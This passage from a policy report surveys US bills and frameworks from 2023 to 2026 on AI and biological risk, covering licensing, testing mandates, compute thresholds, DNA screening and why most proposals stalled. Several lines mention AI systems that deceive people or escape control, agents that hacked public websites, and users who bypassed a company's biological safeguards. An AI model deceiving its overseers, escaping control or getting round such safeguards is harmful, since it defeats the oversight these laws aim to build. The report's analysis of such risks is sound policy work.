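The senators also wanted people to be able to sue AI companies for breaches of privacy, violations of civil rights and other harms. They asked Congress to make clear that Section 230 does not protect AI companies from such lawsuits.

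The framework did not mention biology or weapons, although Blumenthal had spoken about pandemic viruses at the hearing. Its examples of harm were deepfakes, child sexual abuse material and election interference, and its national security passage was about keeping advanced technology from China, Russia and other adversaries. The required testing could have included biological risks, but a company might also have met the requirement by testing only for bias.

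Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023). Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) pointed out that licensing would first require defining its key elements. Blumenthal and Hawley did not introduce their bill on testing advanced AI until September 2025, and by then they had dropped the license.

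### The four senators' framework, April 2024

Romney, Jack Reed, Jerry Moran and Angus King proposed a framework that covered fewer dangers in more detail. Under the text in AGORA's *Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), a model would need a license only if its developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it and it was either a broadly capable general-purpose model or one intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

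The senators took the threshold from President Biden's executive order of October 2023 but left out the order's lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. A biological design tool would therefore have needed a thousand times as much computation to fall under their plan as to fall under the order's reporting rules.

The controls would have required companies that sold or rented large amounts of computing power to vet their customers and report big purchases. A developer would have had to notify the overseer before training a covered model, build in safeguards against the four kinds of threat, and protect the model from theft. The developer would then have needed a license to release the model. Officials could license a low-risk model for open release and restrict a riskier one to vetted customers or limited public use.

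The overseer would have considered only whether the safeguards against those four threats were sufficient, so it could not have refused a license over privacy or job losses. One option for the overseer was an interagency body like the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which examines foreign purchases of American companies.

The framework was only a proposal, although AGORA labels it "enacted". The senators asked for comments by May 17, according to the Office of Senator Reed. In its *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) praised the attention to extreme risks but objected that the plan dealt only with misuse. MIRI wanted the framework to also cover AI systems that people could not control, which might cause a catastrophe even when their users meant well.

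### The Preserving American Dominance in AI Act

The four senators and Maggie Hassan introduced their bill, S. 5616, on December 19, 2024. Its official text, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024), refers to the September 2023 hearing at which Jeff Alstott warned of gaps in the government's authority.

| Stage | April framework | December bill |
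|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Sellers report large purchases and vet customers | Large data centers report their location and owner; sellers of advanced chips and cloud computing vet foreign customers |
| Before training | Developer notifies the overseer | No notice required |
| During training | Safeguards and protection against theft | Required standards for red teaming and cybersecurity, with reports on compliance |
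| Release | Evaluation and license | Evaluation, notice and a possible review |
| Overseer | Four options | New office in the Department of Commerce |

The bill kept the threshold of 10^26 operations and added the condition that the model be "accessible to users in the United States". The wording is awkward because an unreleased model may not yet have any users. The sponsors presumably meant models that a developer planned to offer to Americans.

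The Department of Commerce would have had 180 days to set up an Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office. The President would appoint its head, subject to Senate approval, and eight agencies, including the Department of Health and Human Services, would each lend it at least one employee for a year or more. The office would need experts in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics.

Its most important task for biology would have been to design an evaluation that every developer of a covered model had to run. The evaluation would compare the model's danger with a "baseline risk", meaning a person's ability to create a biological or other listed threat without a covered model. This is very close to a measure of uplift. However, a person without a covered model might still have a weaker chatbot. As those chatbots improved, the baseline would rise, and a new model could appear to add little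 even if AI as a whole was adding a great deal.

The developer would run the evaluation itself, send the results to the office and give notice that it wanted to release the model. The office could then ask for more material and start a review, which it would have to finish within 90 days of accepting the notice. It could forbid the release if it found that the developer had not done enough about the biological, chemical, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. It would have to explain its decision, and the developer could request another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, with a 90-day limit in each case.

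Senator Hassan's office described this as a "presumption of approval". The bill did not require officials to review any model the first time a developer gave notice. It also did not expressly require the developer to wait 90 days, although Commerce could have set timelines by regulation. Without such a rule, a developer might have published a model's weights while officials were still deciding whether to review it.

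Anyone who knowingly released a model after the office had forbidden it could have faced up to ten years in prison. Breaking any other requirement, including the duty to run the evaluation, could have led to a fine of up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year. A year of fines at that rate would ruin a small company, but a large one might accept them if a release was valuable enough. The bill also authorized $50 million for the office.

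The American Institute of Physics's record of the Preserving American Dominance in AI Act lists no action after the bill's introduction. The sponsors introduced it only 15 days before the 118th Congress ended, and one of them, Romney, was about to retire, so they probably meant it as a model for other bills.

### One model above the threshold and one below

A common rule of thumb estimates the computation used in training as six operations for each parameter (a learned number in the model) multiplied by each token (a word or part of a word) in the training text. Suppose two companies each build a general-purpose chatbot with one trillion parameters. The first trains its model on 17 trillion tokens, and the second uses 16 trillion:

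- **First model:** 6 × 10^12 × 1.7 × 10^13 = 1.02 × 10^26 operations
- **Second model:** 6 × 10^12 × 1.6 × 10^13 = 0.96 × 10^26 operations

Under the December bill, the first company would have to follow the standards for red teaming and cybersecurity, run the government's evaluation, report the results and perhaps undergo a review. The second company would have none of these duties, though it used only about 6 percent less text. It would be exempt even if its text included more biology and its model gave better advice about failed experiments. If it later trained the model on another trillion tokens, the total would pass the threshold, but it might already have released the earlier version.

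The threshold would also become easier to avoid over time. If training algorithms doubled in efficiency each year, as Amodei had estimated, a developer could match the first model three years later with an eighth as many operations, about 1.3 × 10^25, and stay well below the limit. The bill required Commerce to recommend changes to the definition at least every two years, based on what models could do, but only Congress could adopt those changes.

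A computing threshold lets a company estimate before training starts whether its model will be covered, and officials can look for the hardware. The bill would have applied to data centers capable of 10^20 operations a second, which could in theory perform 10^26 operations in about 12 days. The threshold is therefore a practical way to choose which models to examine first, but it is a poor measure of biological danger and would miss most specialized design tools.

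### Giving federal testers a legal basis

Some members wanted to strengthen the government's ability to test AI without giving it power over releases. The Future of AI Innovation Act would have written into law the AI Safety Institute at NIST, which worked with developers voluntarily. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill. The version it sent to the full Senate in December 2024, the U.S. Senate's *S. 4178* (2024), defines a foundation model by the breadth of its training data and its uses, with no computing threshold. Writing the institute into law would have made it harder for a later administration to abolish, but developers could still have declined to cooperate.

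The Department of Energy AI Act, from July 2024, would have provided much more money. AGORA's *Department of Energy AI Act* (2024) puts the amount at $2.4 billion a year for five years, to be spent on AI research, computing and risk evaluation. The U.S. Senate's *Department of Energy AI Act* cites the department's 17 national laboratories, with more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, and the classified computing that supports the nuclear stockpile.

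These are good reasons to have the department test for dangers that officials cannot discuss publicly. But the bill was mainly about using AI for science and security, and according to AGORA, it applied primarily to the government. Neither bill became law in the 118th Congress.

### Objections and replies

The sponsors of S. 5616 tried to answer the complaint that regulation would slow American companies. The bill covered only models beyond those that existed in April 2024, limited the evaluation to a few extreme risks and set a 90-day deadline for reviews. That is still a long time when companies release new models every few months, and a developer that disagreed with the office could have faced two more rounds of the same length. The delay would be easier to justify for a model much more capable than its predecessors than for a small update, but the bill did not clearly distinguish the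 two.

Developers of open-weight models had more reason to worry about the bill. It counted publishing a model's weights as releasing the model, and these developers would find it harder to show that they had reduced the risk. Supporters reply that open release is more dangerous. The April framework handled open release better by offering open licenses to low-risk models.

The bill also counted anyone who fine-tuned a covered model as a developer, so a start-up that adapted someone else's large open model could have faced duties meant for its original developer. American courts could have done little to a foreign developer that posted its weights online.

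The most serious objection is that methods for measuring the danger were weak. Commerce would have had one year to design an evaluation and decide what counted as passing, when researchers had barely begun to measure uplift. A 90-day review could include questions and written tasks but would rarely leave time for a laboratory trial like the one later run in Boston.

Supporters can reply that regulators need not wait for proof that a model is dangerous. An office could require other companies to take precautions like those Anthropic and OpenAI adopted in 2025. But it would then be likely to require precautions for some safe models and miss some dangerous ones, so revising the tests regularly would matter more than getting the first version right.

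Regulatory capture is another concern, because large companies can pay for lawyers and testers, and officials may hope to work for them later. Blumenthal and Hawley proposed strong conflict-of-interest rules for their oversight body. The December bill contained no special conflict-of-interest rules, only a statement that new requirements should "not bar new entrants". The threshold protected small companies more than this statement did, because few of them could afford to train a model large enough to reach it.

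### Hawley and Blumenthal try again in 2025

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, S. 2938, on September 29, 2025. The bill would give the Department of Energy 90 days to create a testing program and require every developer of a system trained with more than 10^26 operations to take part. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request. The Markey–Budd assessment bill would not have given health officials the power to demand these materials.

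Under S. 2938, a developer that refused to participate could not release its system and would pay at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. As long as the developer cooperated, it could release the system even if the test results were alarming. The bill therefore proposes mandatory testing rather than licensing, although the department would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight within 360 days, including any licensing requirements. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

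The bill lists "weaponization" by foreign adversaries, terrorist organizations and other enemies of the government among the dangers to test for. This would clearly cover biological weapons, although the bill does not mention biology. It gives much more space to systems that deceive people or escape their control. The department would also consider nationalization as a way to manage superintelligent AI.

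Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) objected that the demand for information, backed by fines, amounted to regulation in practice and would probably lead to more regulation. It added that the bill provided no new money, so the department would have to pay for the tests from its existing budget. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* listed no action after the bill's introduction as of November 2025.

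### The proposals of 2026

In the House, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, drafted a bill that would have blocked some state AI laws for three years. One safety group said it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). On July 23 they replaced it with the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) describes as a system of audits, incident reports and risk assessments.

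Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer that passed 10^26 operations would face only the lightest duties, reporting on its models and on incidents. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, it would have to register, publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly independent audit only if it also had $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. The largest developers would form a third tier.

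Representative Obernolte's office argued in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* that tying the rules to large investments would spare smaller innovators unnecessary paperwork. It would also exempt a small company whose model was dangerous. Under the U.S. House's *The FRONTIER Act*, a model's risk was acceptable if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risks, considering how large and how likely each was. For biology, that would mean weighing possible cures against the small and uncertain chance of a pandemic.

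Another bill, which Ted Lieu introduced that July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Such an order could not shut down private copies of an open-weight model.

Interest grew in September 2026, when current and former employees of Anthropic and OpenAI warned publicly about their companies' products. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that Hawley and Blumenthal asked Senate leaders for a vote on S. 2938, writing that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Their letter cited AI agents that had hacked into public websites rather than biology. House Speaker Mike Johnson warned against smothering innovation, and President Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax.

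Biology was more prominent in Senate talks among Majority Leader John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar. Cruz, who had opposed broad regulation in 2023, said they were working on catastrophic risks from biological or nuclear threats. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft bill would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophes. The government could block an unsafe model, and the company could challenge the decision in court.

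The negotiators disagreed about who should run the tests, and Klobuchar insisted on a role for government experts. They also considered letting the Secretary of Commerce require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). The talks had stalled by September 29 (Everett and Gold, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, 2026). The following week Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, published her own principles, which included a federal role in testing (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

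*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three stronger proposals made by early December: a draft SAFE AI Act from three House members, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, much as Romney's group had proposed two years earlier.

| Proposal | Who would test | Could the government stop a release? |
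|---|---|---|
| S. 2938 | Department of Energy | Only if the developer refused to take part |
| Revised FRONTIER Act | Independent organizations | Yes |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Yes; every covered model would need approval |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Yes |

The SAFE draft, the only one of these three proposals with a Republican sponsor, would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before public release, which matters for biology because employees or thieves could misuse an unreleased model. The draft could also limit how quickly developers increased their models' abilities. But most of its rules would take effect only after 18 months.

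### What federal law requires

Federal law makes it a crime to develop a biological weapon, with or without AI. But no federal statute requires developers to test AI models for biological danger, report the results, obtain a license or submit the models for review before release. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including its reporting rules, in January 2025.

The Trump administration influences what developers do. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's approval requirement would in effect formalize the administration's current approach. They also wrote that a White House task force had given leading developers until December 31, 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. That deadline depends on voluntary commitments.

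California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports for the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Developers in those states may therefore have to explain how they manage catastrophic risks, even though no federal law requires it.

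## Which proposals advanced, which stalled, and why

Neither chamber of the 118th Congress, which ended on January 3, 2025, passed a bill devoted mainly to AI and biological weapons. But Congress did enact several related provisions in the annual defense authorization act, including one that requires the Pentagon to review how it deals with biological attacks and AI.

### How far each proposal got

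A bill advances when a committee holds a hearing on it or reports it to the full chamber, or when one chamber passes it. Congress can then enact it on its own or as part of another bill. A general hearing on AI and biology doesn't count as progress for any particular bill.

| Proposal | Furthest stage | Last action in the 118th Congress |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk assessment (S. 2399, H.R. 4704) | Introduced | Sent to Senate committee July 19, 2023, and House subcommittee July 21 |
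| AI preparedness strategy (S. 2346) | Introduced | Sent to committee July 18, 2023 |
| National Academies study (section 407 of S. 2333) | Reported | Placed on Senate calendar September 6, 2023 |
| New DNA screening guidance (S. 2356) | Introduced; similar text reported in S. 2333 | S. 2333 placed on Senate calendar September 6, 2023 |
| Mandatory DNA screening (S. 2400, H.R. 4702) | Introduced | Sent to Senate committee July 19, 2023, and House subcommittee July 21 |
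| DNA screening standards (H.R. 9194) | Approved in committee | Voice vote September 11, 2024 |
| Blumenthal–Hawley licensing plan | Never introduced | Published September 2023 |
| Federal review of powerful models (S. 5616) | Introduced | Introduced December 19, 2024 |
| Legal basis for the AI Safety Institute (S. 4178) | Reported | Sent to full Senate December 2024 |
| Emergency money for CBRN work (Senate roadmap) | Not enacted | Roadmap published May 15, 2024 |
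| Pentagon biodefense reviews that cover AI | Enacted inside another bill | Signed December 23, 2024 |

The table leaves out the Department of Energy AI Act and the MedShield Act, which were mainly about using AI. Neither became law.

None of the AI or DNA proposals that committees approved would have required AI developers or DNA suppliers to do anything. They provided for a study, advice, voluntary standards and a more secure status for a testing institute that companies would not have to work with. The Markey–Budd bills also imposed no requirements on companies, but no committee voted on them, so the absence of requirements was not enough to advance a bill.

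A bill's contents can also become law under another bill's number. Negotiators put their compromise on H.R. 8070, the House defense bill for fiscal year 2025, into H.R. 5009, an unrelated bill called the WILD Act, and it became law under H.R. 8070's title. LegiList shows H.R. 8070 itself as stuck in the Senate from July 2024. A proposal on AI and biology could have become law in the same way, so the text of the large laws matters as well as the fate of each bill.

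### What Congress enacted

The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2024, which became law in December 2023, seems to have contained little or nothing on AI and biological weapons. *FY24 NDAA AI Tracker* (Kaushik, Alexander and Titus, 2023) listed 24 AI provisions in the House and Senate drafts, on subjects such as shipyards, aerial refueling and deepfakes. None concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The main AI measures in the final act included rewards for finding flaws in models the military might use and a prize for detecting AI-generated content, according to Axios' *What you need to know about AI in the NDAA* (2023).

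Timing probably explains part of this. The Senate committee approved its draft on July 11, 2023, a week before Edward Markey and Ted Budd introduced their bills and two weeks before Dario Amodei testified. Senators could still have added something later, as they did with other AI provisions.

The act for fiscal year 2025 went further. The table combines ETO's list of the act's AI provisions with the biotechnology sections of the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2025* (2025), which Congress enacted as part of the same law. ETO is the group that runs the AGORA database.

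| Section | Who must act | Task |
|---|---|---|
| 225 | The Pentagon's AI council | Identify AI models that would be risky in an adversary's hands, and advise Congress |
| 236 | Secretary of Defense | Try out AI for biotechnology with private partners |
| 1069 | Secretary of Defense | Review biodefense, including biological attacks and AI |
| 1638 | No one named | Keep AI from weakening nuclear safeguards or human control of nuclear weapons (a statement of policy) |
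| 6501 | Director of National Intelligence | Write a strategy on threats from biotechnology within 120 days |
| 6502 | National Counterproliferation and Biosecurity Center | Coordinate intelligence on foreign biological threats for health agencies |
| 6503 | Director of National Intelligence | Have experts assess threats from adversaries' use of biological data |
| 6504 | National Security Agency | Set up a center to help protect AI systems from manipulation |

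Only section 1069 deals with AI and biological attacks together. It requires reviews by the end of 2026 and the end of 2029, according to AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1069 ("Biodefense posture reviews")* (2024). Each review must identify the methods the Pentagon uses "to address biological attacks with emerging artificial intelligence and cyber capabilities". This could refer to attacks that involve AI or to the use of AI to defend against attacks. If it means the latter, the Pentagon might meet the requirement by listing its own software.

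On either reading, the Pentagon has to describe its methods, but it doesn't have to estimate how much AI helps an attacker. Section 1069 improves on the Markey–Budd strategy bill in one way, by requiring a second review. It also requires recommendations for strengthening the Pentagon's biodefense. The Pentagon must give the defense committees an unclassified version, though it may put sensitive material in a classified annex.

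Section 225 comes closest to the proposals for testing models. The law firm Mintz (2024) reported that the council must look for models that "could pose a national security risk if accessed by an adversary". A model that could help a hostile state build a biological weapon would fit that description. The council can recommend new laws, but ETO's summary mentions no power to make a developer cooperate or hold back a model.

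Sections 6501 to 6503 cover biology and mostly concern foreign governments. They do not mention AI, although the biological data in section 6503 could include data that developers use to train biological design tools.

A draft from the U.S. House of Representatives (2024) would have had the Pentagon study whether to build a secure computing environment for testing AI models trained on biological data. This proposal seems to have been dropped, since it does not appear in ETO's list of enacted provisions.

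Kaushik and colleagues found that, in the 2024 defense spending bills, the Senate committee paid particular attention to the Pentagon's AI office and a new program called Alpha-1. The House committee's summary mentioned AI only in connection with business practices. The regular 2025 spending bills for defense, homeland security and health listed on LegiList's page were all unfinished when the Congress ended.

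### What the House has passed since

The House has since passed two narrower bills. The first, H.R. 1736, deals with terrorists' use of generative AI (systems such as chatbots that produce text or images). The House passed it by voice vote on November 19, 2025, and the Senate sent it to its homeland security committee the next day, according to LegiScan.

The text in the Congressional Record calls for assessments of the terrorist threat from generative AI. Each would recommend countermeasures and cover cases from the previous calendar year in which foreign terrorist groups or individuals used or tried to use the technology to recruit people or to improve their ability to develop or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

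This would give Congress a regular official account of known attempts, which it lacks, but little information about a capability nobody had yet tried to use.

The second bill, H.R. 3029, succeeds the DNA standards bill. The House took it up on July 20, 2026 under suspension of the rules. It went to the Senate Commerce Committee the next day, according to BillTrack50. Neither bill would require anything of AI developers, and neither has become law.

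### Why most of the proposals stalled

Most bills fail, which is enough to explain why S. 2399 and S. 2346, which no committee took up, did not pass. LegiList's page covers 36 bills from the 118th Congress, many of them on biodefense or health emergencies. Only two became law under their own numbers, and both were bills that Congress felt it had to pass: the 2023 agreement on the federal debt limit and that year's defense authorization act. The low success rate doesn't explain the failure to renew PAHPA as well, because Congress had renewed it twice before. The House also passed other biodefense bills in that Congress, including one on the Department of Homeland Security's detection of biological threats and another on countering weapons of mass destruction.

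Dependence on a larger bill explains more. The National Academies study and the new screening guidance both stalled when members fought over drug shortages and spending in the PAHPA renewal. However, negotiators had already dropped the AI study from the December 2024 health package before it collapsed, so passing the package would not have enacted the study. Congress also passed a defense act in both years. The second was expected to be the last chance for AI bills in that Congress, but many were left out, according to National Law Review's *Key Provisions on Artificial Intelligence in Fiscal Year 2025 NDAA* (2025). These proposals could have been added to a defense act, but too few people with influence over it wanted to include them.

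Divided government made agreement harder. Republicans controlled the House, Democrats controlled the Senate and the presidency, and the PAHPA dispute was partly partisan. But the Senate passed its version of the 2024 defense act 86 to 11, according to Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill* (2023), and the two chambers then settled their differences. Republicans have controlled both chambers and the presidency since January 2025, but mandatory DNA screening still has not passed, even with a Republican as its lead sponsor in the Senate.

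Split jurisdiction may also explain why DNA screening bills stalled. Depending on how sponsors wrote them, these bills have gone to the health or commerce committee in the Senate and to the Energy and Commerce or Science committee in the House. A supporter on one committee cannot make another committee act. The Markey–Budd bills did not face this problem in the Senate, where both went to a single committee on which both sponsors sat. That committee approved a different study of AI instead.

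President Biden's executive order of October 2023 may have made some bills seem less necessary. The best example is the proposed National Academies study, because the order led to a similar one. The order does little to explain why mandatory DNA screening failed, because its screening requirement applied only to buyers with federal funding. The Markey–Budd bills had also gone three months without committee action before Biden signed the order.

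Doubts about the evidence hurt proposals to license or review models the most. S. 5616 relied on a test of biological risk that nobody had yet designed. Kuiken (2023), an analyst at the Congressional Research Service, warned members in November that regulation could have unintended effects. Limits on who could use AI models, what data developers could train them on, or what the models could do might each make biological design tools less capable. S. 2399, which only asked for a study, also failed, even though it would have cost little and might have resolved some of the uncertainty.

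The evidence on industry opposition is mixed. Investors such as Andrew Ng and Martin Casado had argued against regulating AI models or had played down the danger, and companies that would have needed licenses had obvious reasons to object. But S. 5616 expired 15 days after it was introduced, which left little time to lobby against it. Opposition explains what happened to the DNA screening proposals even less well. Hopkins lists industry support for legal requirements as one reason the idea has gained ground, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative reports that major American synthesis companies have endorsed legislation covering the whole domestic market.

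No single explanation covers every case, but the provisions that became law shared several advantages. They gave work to the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies, placed no new duties on AI developers and were part of a bill that leaders were determined to pass. Some also had the support of the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, chaired by Senator Todd Young, which drew up proposals in May 2024 and worked with Congress to turn them into provisions of the defense act. Markey and Budd made a similarly modest request but wanted the health department to carry it out, and the main bill on that department's emergency work never passed.

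The bills on assessment and planning seem to have stalled more because they were a low priority than because of active opposition. The public record shows no organized campaign against them, but also no one with enough influence insisting that a larger bill include them.

### The House hearing of December 17, 2025

Congress returned to the subject in December 2025, when the oversight subcommittee of House Energy and Commerce held a hearing on AI and biology. Jassi Pannu argued that biological design tools had received too little attention compared with chatbots, a different emphasis from most of the testimony members had heard in 2023. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation was testing language models with their developers, but it had done nothing comparable for biological models or automated laboratories.

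Pannu said that developers often released new biological models without basic safety checks, and that researchers did not agree on which abilities were dangerous or how to test for them. She acknowledged that existing models had significant limitations and that most were research tools for experts. But she said that AI agents, which can carry out a series of tasks for a user, were making those tools easier for non-experts to use.

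She asked Congress for five things:

- authority for the center to define the small group of biological AI models that could endanger society;
- money for it to track language models, agents and laboratory robots;
- a White House framework for controlling access to the most sensitive biological data;
- safety rules from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) that deal with organisms and toxins designed by AI;
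- a law on gene synthesis.

These requests were narrower than Tom Inglesby's 2023 proposal to require tests of any model with serious biological risks. Pannu wanted the center to first decide which biological models deserved attention, and to review the list at least every six months. That could spare most researchers needless paperwork but would leave much to the center's judgment.

In the request about NIH, Pannu wanted the safety guidelines to specify when a human safety expert must examine a genetic design produced by an AI model. Existing guidelines assume that a scientist deliberately chooses each genetic change and can therefore say in advance what precautions the work needs. When a model produces the design, the scientist may not know which features it drew from its training data.

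Pannu's proposal to restrict training data is probably the most contentious. She compared it to the limits on access to health records, which many scientists already accept, and noted that more than 100 researchers had endorsed targeted controls at a conference earlier that year. Kuiken's concern applies here, because restricting training data could also make a tool worse at designing medicines. Much depends on whether the government can keep the restricted portion as small as Pannu intended.

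### What had survived by late 2026

Congress has acted on parts of this list, but slowly. In June 2026 the House Science Committee approved Representative Jay Obernolte's bill to establish the center in law and authorize its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The Congressional Research Service reports that S. 3952, a new version of the Future of AI Innovation Act, would require work on safeguards against using AI to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats.

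Several of the data bills focus more on sharing than on control. S. 4069 would have NIST set standards to make biological datasets ready for use in AI, and H.R. 9307 and S. 4770 would create a central resource for access to biological data. These bills fit the biotechnology commission's view, which Pannu described in her testimony, that such data is a strategic resource. The commission had also endorsed security controls on the most sensitive data. If Congress makes data easier to use without adopting those controls, it could help both medical researchers and people who want to misuse design tools.

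The commission has also continued to influence defense policy. President Trump signed a defense act for fiscal year 2026 that treats biotechnology as an important part of national security, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biotech Eyed as Key National Security Capability in Defense Law* (2026). In March 2026, a House committee voted 45 to 0 for a bill to assess the risks of foreign adversaries' AI and 46 to 0 for one on biodefense diplomacy, according to LegiList's *Chemical and biological weapons*.

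There are many proposals on biosecurity and AI. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) covers them in an appendix of about 15 pages.

The White House has moved faster than Congress. Besides the DNA screening policy of November 2026, it issued a policy in July on high-risk life sciences research. According to the Congressional Research Service, this policy covers plans to make or modify certain dangerous organisms that researchers first designed on a computer. It generally does not prohibit work done entirely on computers, including developing design software, unless a country or organization of concern is involved.

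AI companies have also proposed rules for themselves. In June 2026 Anthropic published a plan under which frontier developers would test their models for catastrophic risks, reduce those risks, publish their findings and answer to a government agency. Three months later it reported that some users had bypassed its biological safeguards and its restrictions on access from certain regions. The company described these users as working scientists and did not say they intended harm.

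The Congressional Research Service says the next Congress, the 120th, could write the new policies into law, pass different legislation, or leave the matter to the executive branch and supervise its work. The Pentagon must finish its first review under section 1069 by December 31, 2026, and then has 30 days to send it to the defense committees. The review could arrive as late as January 30, 2027, almost four weeks after the bills now pending expire.
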